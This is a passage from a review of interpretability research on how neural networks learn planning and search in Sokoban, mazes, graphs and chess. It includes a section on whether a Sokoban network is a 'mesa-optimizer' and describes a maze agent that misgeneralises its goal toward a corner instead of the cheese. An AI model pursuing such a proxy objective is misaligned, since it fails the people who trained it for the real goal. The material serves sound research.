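On a 40-by-40 board, the paths represented in the network's activations faded after 10 to 15 squares. In the corridor example, each square passes on 0.8 of its value, so after 12 squares only 0.8¹² ≈ 0.07 would be left. Training on small boards never required the network to maintain longer paths. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the level with the fork.

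The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but the detailed account in its appendix attributes the success to 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic. The corridor example suggests why 1.2 is more plausible. A factor of 1.2 raises the per-square multiplier from 0.8 to 0.96, so a path keeps about 61% of its strength after 12 squares. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so activation and any error in it grow with every square. Even 1.2 only slows the fading, and the adjusted network failed again on much larger boards.

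These successes cover only a few handmade levels, so they don't show that the adjustment helps with large puzzles in general. They are still strong evidence about the original failure, because the researchers fixed it without any new training, using one number they chose based on what they had learned about the mechanism. That fix would be unlikely to work if the network had only learned a collection of patterns for ten-by-ten boards.

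New walls, more boxes and larger boards are new instances of the same game, but changed rules would require a different transition model, and the network's transition model is in its kernels. If each push moved a box two squares, the kernels would still extend paths one square at a time. The search agent in the grid made a similar mistake before it had the new rule. The Sokoban network's input includes the state and, through the positions of the targets, a limited kind of goal, but no description of the domain's rules, so the only ways to correct the network would be to retrain it or to rewrite its kernels by hand.

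Guez and colleagues also obtained good results with DRC networks in mazes, in a game about keys and locked boxes, and in several Atari games, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC network that plays Mini PacMan. The design and training method worked across these games, but each game had its own separately trained network. Guez and colleagues describe the result in Sokoban as an algorithm for approximate planning "tailored to the domain", and the kernels support this description.

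### The claim that it is a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a "mesa-optimizer" if it is itself an optimizer. *Pacing Outside the Box* presented the Sokoban network as a clear-cut example before anyone had analysed its weights. The forum reader's question about deeper feature extraction partly challenged this label, since their definition of an optimizer requires internal search. Another reader had long considered the network one of the best examples. In reply, one of the researchers called it a very good candidate but said it remained to be seen exactly how good.

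*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* makes the stronger claim that the network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. "Agentic" here means that the network pursues a goal through actions, unlike earlier candidates that only fitted curves to data. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues again call the network a concrete example in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the 2026 conference where the paper appeared, but they describe one of its parts more cautiously as "sort of a value function".

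The evidence that these networks search internally is now fairly good, at least for the route of a box, but the evidence that they represent an objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels act as a value function, an estimate of how good each action would be. Positive activation spreads along paths from targets, negative activation spreads along paths from obstacles, and the network selects the path with the stronger activation. However, the activations don't include the penalty of 0.1 points per step. The researchers consider this a harmless difference between the network's objective and the reward that trained it.

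The experiment with the two unfinished routes shows that difference, because the network chose the longer route even though it required six more pushes and would lose at least 0.6 points as a result. But a network with exactly the right objective and an imperfect search would also choose the longer route if its search normally found short routes and the researchers had disturbed that process. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a different objective from a shortcut in the search. The network also has an output that estimates future reward, which Taufeeque and colleagues think probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network has information about route length but doesn't use it to choose the route.

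The network's objective is also hard to separate from its search. In a chess program, a programmer can replace the function that scores positions and leave the search unchanged. In the Sokoban network, the goal of bringing boxes to targets is partly in the weights that start paths at targets and partly in the kernels that connect those paths to boxes. Moving a target changes where the paths lead, but there is no obvious place to insert a different goal, such as keeping all the boxes apart. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicit objective, though not a replaceable one, and a tendency built into many kernels is a borderline case of an explicit objective.

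On balance, the label fits in a narrow sense. The network finds routes by internally generating and eliminating candidates, which makes it a useful test case for methods of detecting planning. Its search works only on grids where boxes move one square at a time, so it isn't the kind of optimizer Hubinger and colleagues worried about most, one whose search and objective carry over to the real world.

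FAR.AI researchers had reached a similar conclusion about a simpler network, and studying that network led to the work on Sokoban. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes it as "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. But the paper considers it of little use for studying more capable optimizers, because its range of goals is so limited.

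## Search algorithms learned in mazes and small graphs

Mazes and small graphs have well-known solution methods, each with well-known weaknesses. A researcher can therefore guess which method a network has learned and test the network on cases where that method should fail.

### An agent with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that takes an image of a maze as input and steers an agent to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes, always with the cheese in the top right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Hubinger and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical failure in their red doors example.

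Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 in which a strong activation marks the position of the cheese. They replaced these 11 with the same channels from a different maze. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's most likely move at the fork between its two destinations changed in only 11% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in a different place, the move changed in 40%. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position. A figure well below 100% is expected in the second case, because the new position may lie down the same corridor as the old one.

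Changing one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to redirect the agent. When the researchers set a single point in one channel to a high value, the agent tended to walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked best for places near the agent's usual route to the top right corner. To measure the effect, they took the probabilities *p* of the *n* moves that lead straight to the target and calculated their geometric mean:

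(*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,200 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model raised the accuracy to 82.4% using the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the fork to the cheese, along with the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork still helped predict the agent's choice after the model accounted for the number of steps. The choices of a planner that compared path lengths would depend only on the steps,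 since it can't walk through walls. The agent's choice of destination therefore looks like a heuristic that responds to cheese nearby in the picture.

Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals depending on the context. Unlike the Sokoban network, it has a place where an experimenter can insert a new destination. But a planner and an agent that followed the rule "go towards the marked square" would both need to represent the destination, so this representation doesn't show that the network plans. An agent with only that rule would get stuck behind walls, so this one must have some further way of dealing with corridors and dead ends. The experiments don't show whether it works out a route in advance. One way to find out would be to block a distant corridor and check whether the agent's move at the fork changes.

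### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, gave transformers mazes as text. Each input listed the pairs of connected neighbouring squares in random order, followed by the start and the target. The model had to write the path one square at a time. The table shows how their best model did on mazes without loops.

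| Maze size | Exactly the right path | No walls crossed | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% |

The model had trained on mazes that were densely connected only within areas of six by six squares. On the larger mazes, its path still nearly always ended at the target but usually went through a wall, an error that a test checking only the last square would have missed.

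The researchers used probes to reconstruct the maze's walls from the activations at a single token, the marker just before the path begins. The map became clearer during training at about the same time as the model's performance improved. The researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the model uses the map, and the probes found no map in some of their other models that performed well.

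Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested whether a transformer's internal map of a maze affects the path it produces. They studied two transformers that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. In the first layer, attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, gathered the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that followed them. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features, and found features that stood for individual connections.

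Switching on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze could make the model take a route through the wall. Switching a feature off to close an existing passage worked less well. In one model, removal failed every time, but for an unrelated reason. The test mazes had one more connection than the model had seen in training, and it couldn't handle the longer inputs. When the researchers added an extra connection directly to the model's activations instead, this worked in 35% of cases, so its failure on longer inputs was at least partly due to a problem reading them.

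These edits show that the model has a map and uses it, but as with the taxi model, that doesn't amount to planning. The edits would be stronger evidence of look-ahead if the new opening were several squares beyond a fork and the model turned towards it at the fork, because a rule based only on the current square couldn't produce that turn.

### Recurrent networks that run longer on larger mazes

A recurrent network can repeat the same calculation as often as a task requires. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on pictures of 9-by-9 mazes to output the whole path. The networks solved about half of a set of 13-by-13 mazes with the 20 repetitions used in training, and over 70% with five more. Networks of similar depth that couldn't repeat their layers did worse.

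Too many repetitions made these early networks worse, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call "overthinking". They made two changes to prevent it. The network receives the original maze *d* again at every repetition, so that it can't lose track of the problem:

*u*ⱼ = *T*(*u*ⱼ₋₁, *d*),

where *u* stands for the activations and *T* for the repeated layers. They also trained the network to continue from partly finished calculations of random length, so that it couldn't learn to do something special at, say, the fifth repetition. The resulting network learned from 9-by-9 mazes and could solve mazes of 201 by 201.

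This evidence for a general maze-solving algorithm is weaker than it looks, because none of the mazes had loops and the start was always at a dead end. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied both conditions in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. With both restrictions in place, Bansal and colleagues' network solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 when given 3,000 repetitions. When the start could be any open square, its accuracy fell to 72%, even on 9-by-9 mazes. When the mazes contained loops, its accuracy fell sharply as the number of loops grew, and running it for longer didn't help.

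The loops suggest that the network had learned dead-end filling, which repeatedly closes any open square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In a maze where squares A, B, C and D form a corridor from the start at A to the goal at D, let E be the square above B and F the square next to E, above C, with a wall between F and C. F has only one open neighbour, so the algorithm closes it. E then has only one, so it closes too, leaving the path from A to D. Without the wall, B, E, F and C form a loop. Each of these squares has at least two open neighbours, so none of them closes, and the answer wrongly includes E and F.

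Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling and the network on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The outputs were identical in 98.8% of cases, including cases where both were wrong. The shared mistakes are stronger evidence that the two use a similar method, because any two good maze solvers will agree on the right answers.

Dead-end filling explains why the network can solve larger mazes but fails on mazes with loops. Each step depends only on a square and its neighbours, so the same rule works in a maze of any size, given enough repetitions. The rule eliminates corridors that lead nowhere, much as the Sokoban network's kernels erase blocked paths. But it never measures distance, so when a loop creates two routes to the goal, it can't identify the shorter one.

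However, unlike dead-end filling, the network often fails when the start is in the middle of a corridor, and it fails more often when the start has more neighbours. Knutson and colleagues conclude that it has learned the algorithm only approximately. They also found that its activations usually kept switching between two states instead of settling on one, even when the answer was right. A second network, from other researchers, always settled but was less accurate on large mazes, so settling is a poor sign that a network has learned a reliable algorithm.

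Retraining the networks on mazes with loops, created by opening just 1% of the walls at random, greatly improved overall accuracy but made the networks worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. The more varied training replaced a method that was reliable on a narrow range of mazes with one that handled a broader range less reliably. The researchers couldn't identify an algorithm that explained the new behaviour.

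*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a small solver that also learned to fill dead ends. It solved none of the test mazes in Maze-Hard, a set of 30-by-30 mazes with loops. After the researchers added a hidden layer and 11 learned parameters, it solved 99.9% of them. The new layer's activations formed something like a map of distances, which is the information needed to choose between two sides of a loop.

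High scores on mazes without such choices remain hard to interpret. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), networks with only 9,000 to 128,000 parameters solved between 98.9% and 99.9% of 30-by-30 mazes with a single shortest path. Networks that small can't be storing many layouts, but they could be filling in dead ends. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) notes a different problem with Maze-Hard, whose mazes often have more than one shortest path. The benchmark accepts only the path that a particular search program found, so a network can lose marks for an equally short one.

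### Working backwards through a tree

A tree is a set of nodes in which every node except the root, at the top, has exactly one parent. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root to a given leaf, a node without children. The input listed the tree's links in random order, then the target leaf and the root. After training on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes, the model gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of new trees.

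In a tree of seven nodes, for example, the root A has children B and C, B has children D and E, and C has children F and G. The goal is F. From A, the model has to choose between B and C, but the links from A don't indicate which one leads to F.

1. The first layer stores each link at the position of the child, so the position for F now also holds its parent, C. The model also copies the goal, F, to the last position in the text, where it will predict the next node.
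2. In the second layer, an attention head looks for the link that ends in F. It finds C and adds it at the last position.
3. In the third layer, another head looks for the link that ends in C and finds A. The last position now holds the chain from F through C to A.
4. The agent is at A, and the node below A in the chain is C, so the model writes C. It then runs again from C and writes F.

Backward chaining means working from the goal back to the start. A solver working forwards might have to examine both branches at a fork, but one working backwards never has to choose, because every node has only one parent.

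To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with the same head's output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head's output encodes only that node, the swap should make no difference. For goals up to five links away, the model performed almost as well as before. This is stronger evidence than ordinary activation patching, because the researchers had predicted exactly which changes would be harmless.

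One layer gathers the links and each of the other five climbs one level, so the basic method reaches only five links. For longer paths, the model also chains backwards from other nodes and stores these partial paths at positions in the text that no longer serve another purpose. It can then join them to the chain from the goal. Replacing the stored paths had no effect when the goal was up to four links away, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that.

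The model's last two layers also apply a fallback heuristic that favours non-leaf children of the current node. A leaf can't be on the route to a distant goal, and the wrong turn on a long path is often a leaf, so the heuristic does well without any information about where the goal is. The network thus contains a look-ahead algorithm, a way of extending it, and a heuristic for cases that neither can handle.

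The algorithm also depends on the graph being a tree, because if F had two parents, looking up "the link that ends in F" would no longer give a single answer. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the links from the leaves upwards, though the model seemed to use similar mechanisms for other orders.

The limit of five links comes from doing everything in one forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can climb a tree to its root if it writes down each node it reaches. It can then reverse the list to give the path from the root.

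### Searching graphs with many routes

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so a solver has to keep track of more than one possibility. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on graphs with one-way links and no cycles in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. The researchers measured difficulty by how many steps ahead the model must search. If two branches each run for five steps and the goal is at the end of one, the model must search five steps, but if the wrong branch stops after two, searching two steps is enough to rule it out.

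Randomly generated graphs rarely require more than one or two steps of search. A model trained on them did poorly on problems that required five, although its training data included some. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced training set in which all search depths were equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes, including random graphs.

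Its algorithm is faster than climbing one level per layer. At each node's position, the model stores a set of nodes that can be reached from there. In each layer it merges sets that overlap. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, merging them adds node 5 to node 1's set. The distance covered can double with every layer, from one step to two, then four, then eight. The researchers traced this pattern in almost all the examples they examined from the trained model, and their method didn't find it in an untrained one.

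A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps also succeeded at 13 and 14 steps, but not beyond. Six doublings could in principle reach much further, but the model often merged smaller sets than it could have, since nothing in its training rewarded it for reaching more than 12 steps. Training can therefore limit the range of even a correct search algorithm.

On larger graphs, the models often failed to learn the algorithm at all. With the network's size fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't reliably help on graphs of 31 nodes. Letting the model write out its search step by step made the task easier to learn, but it still struggled as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers wouldn't learn to search with standard training. That prediction has not held up well for complete language models,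 which by 2026 solved planning tasks with hundreds of objects by reasoning in writing. The result is better evidence of how hard it is for small networks to learn search from examples alone.

The choice of training examples may matter more than their number. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked when a transformer learns to tell whether two nodes are connected. Let *A* be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of directly linked nodes and for each node paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. The entry for nodes *i* and *j* in *A*ᵏ is above zero exactly when a path of at most *k* steps joins them. In a chain of four nodes, for example, the entry for the two ends is 0 in *A* and *A*², and 1 in *A*³.

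For a simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues proved that *L* layers can do this calculation for distances up to 3ᴸ, because each layer can triple the range. The trained weights split into a part that computes the powers and a part that applies a heuristic, guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many links. Training on graphs within the model's range strengthens the algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it strengthens the heuristic. The algorithm can't solve those larger-distance graphs, but a good guess still reduces the training loss.

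Standard two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 nodes were almost perfect on new random graphs, but almost always failed on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. The longest distance in such a chain is nine steps, which is 3², the most that two layers should be able to handle. When the researchers removed graphs beyond this range from the training data, the models learned the algorithm, so the harder examples had made the models less general.

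*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) extends the theory to depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes and then backs up to try another. A two-layer model can carry out this search efficiently if it writes down its moves, and each further layer doubles how far it can check ahead before a move. The proof that training produces the two-layer mechanism assumes that the first layer is already in place and that the training graphs are highly symmetrical. According to the paper, large trained models seem to search approximately, using heuristics.

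A graph can represent a maze, a set of train connections or a logical argument, so a network that can search any graph could in principle plan in many domains. Saparov and colleagues turned each link in a graph into a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and asked models for the next step of a proof. The models learned this version about as well as the original graph version and had the same trouble with larger graphs. But the researchers trained new networks from scratch on the sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network that had already learned to search graphs could apply that ability to sentences.

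## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers could compare a network's answers on mazes and small graphs with those of a short, exact algorithm, but no such algorithm exists for chess. A network with a fixed number of layers can't examine every continuation, so a strong one must judge positions by their features, look ahead along a few promising lines, or do both. Researchers have searched for look-ahead mostly in the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine.

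### A chess engine without its search

In tournaments, Leela combines a neural network with a search program. The network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program uses the policy to decide which continuations to examine and the value to judge the positions it reaches. It then plays the move it has examined most often.

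Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network alone, without the search program. The network takes in one position and produces move probabilities in a single forward pass. A slightly smaller Leela network playing without search on Lichess reached ratings above 2600, far above those of most amateurs but below those of the best human players.

Search still influenced the network through its training. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains, the policy learns to reproduce the share of a search's visits that went to each move. If 600 of 800 visits went to a knight move, for example, the policy's target for that move would be 75%. The training therefore rewards the network for predicting the result of a search without running one. Both better look-ahead and a larger stock of patterns would improve those predictions.

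The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela has one position for each of the 64 squares, just as a language model has one for each token of text. Each square starts with a description of the piece on it and a list of the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so the designers built part of the geometry of chess into the network. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares.

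After the last layer, the network computes two vectors for every square, *a* for its role as a starting square and *b* for its role as a destination. The score of a move from square *s* to square *t* is

score(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *b*ₜ.

The network discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of this design and notes that it lets researchers link activations to particular squares. Because the score of the immediate move depends only on its two squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store a future move on that move's squares.

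### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Look-ahead should matter most when one concrete line of play decides the game. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have a single winning move and a known best continuation. They count a turn by either side as one move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up.

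In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, checking Black's king in the corner. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, which opens the column in front of the king, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. But a network could choose the sacrifice without looking ahead to that move if it had learned that this kind of sacrifice tends to work against a cornered king.

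To remove puzzles that simple patterns might solve, the researchers used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10% and the strong network gave each at least 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that there was one definite follow-up to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

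This filter favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The figure was 47% before filtering.

Activation patching also required a slightly altered board for each puzzle. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that reduced the strong network's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for that move. From these it picked the board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least overall. In the example, an extra pawn on h6 could work, because it would block the rook's check without interfering with the knight's move to g6.

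### Replacing one square at a time

The researchers then ran the strong network on the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer at a time with those from the altered board. In the early layers, replacing the altered square's activations had the largest effect, because the boards differed only there. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, because the network uses that square's activations to compute the move's score. In the middle layers, the square where the follow-up move lands had an unusually large effect.

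They measured the effect in log-odds. If the right move has probability *p*, its log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the two where the player's moves land averaged 0.55. The table gives both figures as probabilities.

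| Probability before patching | After a drop of 0.55 | After a drop of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 75% | 63% | 31% |
| 90% | 84% | 58% |

The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against the best of 61 others. The effect is large on average but varies a lot between puzzles. Jenner told Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a 2024 podcast interview, that some of the filtered puzzles showed no effect at all.

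The opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way, even in puzzles where it landed on a separate square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter much. Another possibility is that damaging the network's information about the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse.

### From the follow-up back to the first move

If the network uses the follow-up move to choose its first move, information has to travel between the two moves' squares. Of the network's 360 attention heads, one had a much larger average effect than the rest when each was patched individually. This head is called L12H12, after its layer and its number within the layer.

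Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that determine how much information one square receives from the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 carried information from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. In the knight sacrifice, the follow-up's square is h4 and the first move's square is g6.

Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the head together had a much smaller effect. But this result depends on puzzles that involve sacrifices. In puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than zeroing the one.

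Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after the follow-up move. The researchers identified 22 heads whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they blocked the heads matching the type of piece that makes the follow-up from carrying information away from the square where it lands. The log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

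The probe for the follow-up copies the form of an attention head. For a first move that lands on square *t*₁, it gives every square *y* the score

(*U h*ᵧ) · (*V h*ₜ₁),

where *h* stands for a square's activations and *U* and *V* are matrices learned by the probe. The highest score is the probe's prediction of where the follow-up will land. This is the probe that reached 92% accuracy, against 15% on the copy with random weights, and it did best after layer 12. However, the researchers had selected puzzles with one clear follow-up that the network would find, so the 92% doesn't apply to ordinary positions.

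The probe has also been less useful for steering than the Sokoban probes. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurt the network's play, but random changes of similar size did too. The team had no result in which adding a direction made the network follow a different line. The causal evidence therefore comes from the patched squares and the attention heads, which show where important information is but not exactly what it represents.

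### How much of Leela's play this explains

Jenner and colleagues claim that look-ahead plays an important part in many tactically complex positions. They don't describe the algorithm behind it, and they studied only positions with a single best line. In a post about the paper, Jenner points out that a network could look ahead without search by examining one promising line and, if it turned out badly, falling back on a safe move chosen by heuristic. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but doubts that it has a search process into which somebody could insert a different goal.

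The mechanisms were much less common in random positions. Jenner notes that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guesses that some look-ahead is always running but often makes no difference, because heuristics have already produced the same answer.

Strength in puzzles is also a poor guide to strength in games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained BT4, a newer Leela network, on puzzle solutions for 2,000 steps. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating without search fell by 258 points, so it scored about one point in five against the original. A mechanism that matters for puzzles could therefore contribute little to the network's overall play.

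### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Diogo Cruz, 2025) applies the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves of the line, which are the network's own next two moves after the follow-up. For the seventh move, Cruz used about 2,200 longer puzzles and a less strict filter. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly higher than that of a probe on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh move, the player's fourth, is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

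The effects depended strongly on where the moves land. Cruz sorted the puzzles by whether successive moves share a square and found the same order of effects for the third and fifth moves:

| What happens before and during the player's later move | Effect of patching that move's square |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
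| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player then moves to that same square | Weak |

The order held only partly for the seventh move. In suitable puzzles, the attention head L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the third's or directly to the first's, and sometimes from the seventh's to the first's.

Other heads mattered in other puzzles. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and L12H17 mattered more when it didn't, mainly in lines of at least five moves. L13H3 contributed in some five-move patterns. When the first three moves all landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 had the largest effects, though Cruz couldn't determine what they do. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, no single head had a large effect.

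### One routine or several

A general look-ahead routine would apply a move to an internal board, find the reply, and repeat. It would work the same way whether or not the reply was a capture or the line ended in mate. Leela's look-ahead depends on these details, which suggests that it uses several specialised routines instead. The attention head L12H12 shows some reuse, since it handles similar sequences of squares at different points in a line. But a detector for a common sequence, such as a sacrifice followed by an attack elsewhere, could be reused in the same way.

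Cruz also found that, in lines where all five moves land on different squares, the opponent's fourth move was harder to read from the activations than the player's fifth. This is odd because a program that plays through a line in order would need the fourth move before it could find the fifth. Leela may store the opponent's moves in a form that the probe reads badly, or it may detect that a certain decisive final move is available without computing every reply leading to it. Exceptions to the pattern in the table also make a single simple rule unlikely.

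Some of the weak effects may have causes other than missing look-ahead. When the player captures on the square the opponent has just moved to, the move may be so obvious that the network hardly needs to anticipate it. And if several heads do the same job, patching one of them will have little effect. The evidence fits several specialised mechanisms that share parts better than one general routine, but it doesn't exclude a shared process that patching didn't detect.

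### Two lines at once

Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions that could help test whether the network considers alternatives. The network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. One of the two had to be correct, and each had to lead to a clear reply and follow-up. The correct line could not end in checkmate, and the moves had to land on squares that Cruz could tell apart. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions.

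Patching the follow-up's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore has information about both lines and uses it to choose a move. But it doesn't necessarily compare them, because probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose two moves have probabilities of 45% each and all others share the remaining 10%. If patching one line lowers the log-odds of its first move by 1, that move falls to 23% and the other rises to 63%, even though the other move's own score hasn't changed.

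Jenner described a more direct test to Filan. In positions with two ways to start a winning attack, the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the team disturbed one of them, but fell when they disturbed both. A network that takes the better of two outcomes would behave like this. However, the team tried this on only a few positions and never published it as an experiment.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that BT4 processes candidate moves separately. The paper breaks the network's activations down into features, many of them interpretable, such as "squares an enemy rook defends". For each of the network's two most probable moves in a position, it lists the 100 features that most influenced that move's probability. The two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of the distinct features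 on them. When one move was much more probable than the other, the overlap was below 2%.

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, but it would fit either a network that looks ahead along several lines at once or one that has separate pattern detectors for knight sacrifices and queen moves. In either case, the moves might compete only at the end, when the network turns their scores into probabilities.

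Cruz also built a few positions by hand with two different first moves that each force mate in two, because the puzzle collection had none. The network sometimes chose neither. L12H12 connected each follow-up move's square to the first move of its own line and to that of the other line. A process that kept the two lines apart would have no obvious use for these crossed connections. In the 609 ordinary puzzles, the head seemed to treat the lines independently, so the crossed connections may be limited to unusual positions. Cruz says the evidence doesn't show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

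### Patterns that span several moves

p.b., a chess player who writes on the forum LessWrong, had made that objection in 2024 in the discussion below the post by Jenner and colleagues. According to p.b., Leela may have learned to recognise multi-move patterns. It might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the open column. With more training, it would add exceptions. For example, the sacrifice fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check.

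Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would hurt it just as much. p.b. argues that the experiments can't distinguish the two explanations even in principle, because they show that the information is present but not how the network obtained it. The two kinds of network would differ on an unfamiliar combination. One with look-ahead could discover that the bishop blocks the check without having seen that defence in training, whereas a pattern recogniser would need to have seen the exception in training.

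Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between learned patterns and algorithms. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for their mirror image, for any rook mate on the same column, or for any attack that a blocking piece can stop. At the general end, the pattern becomes hard to distinguish from an algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads serve many different positions.

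p.b. answered that general parts are not enough. A network may have a circuit that works out where a bishop can go and still not apply it to a defence it has never seen. p.b. proposed a thought experiment in which a network learns both to choose moves and to say whether a position contains a forced mate. The trainer removes one tactical idea from the examples for the mate question but leaves it in those for choosing moves. If the network can follow its own good moves to the end, it should still recognise the mate. Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow idea, and was less sure about a broad one such as all mates on the back row. Success would also be more likely if the two outputs shared most of their computation, so even this experiment might not settle the matter.

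### Composed problems

Leela's value output made a related test possible without new training. If the network picks the first move of a forced mate because it has calculated the mate, its estimated chance of winning should be high, whereas the estimate could stay low if it picks the move by matching a pattern.

p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers invent such positions to be surprising, so they differ from the positions in ordinary games. After removing problems with unusual rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left. In many of them White wins easily and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela never trained to do. p.b. therefore used only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move.

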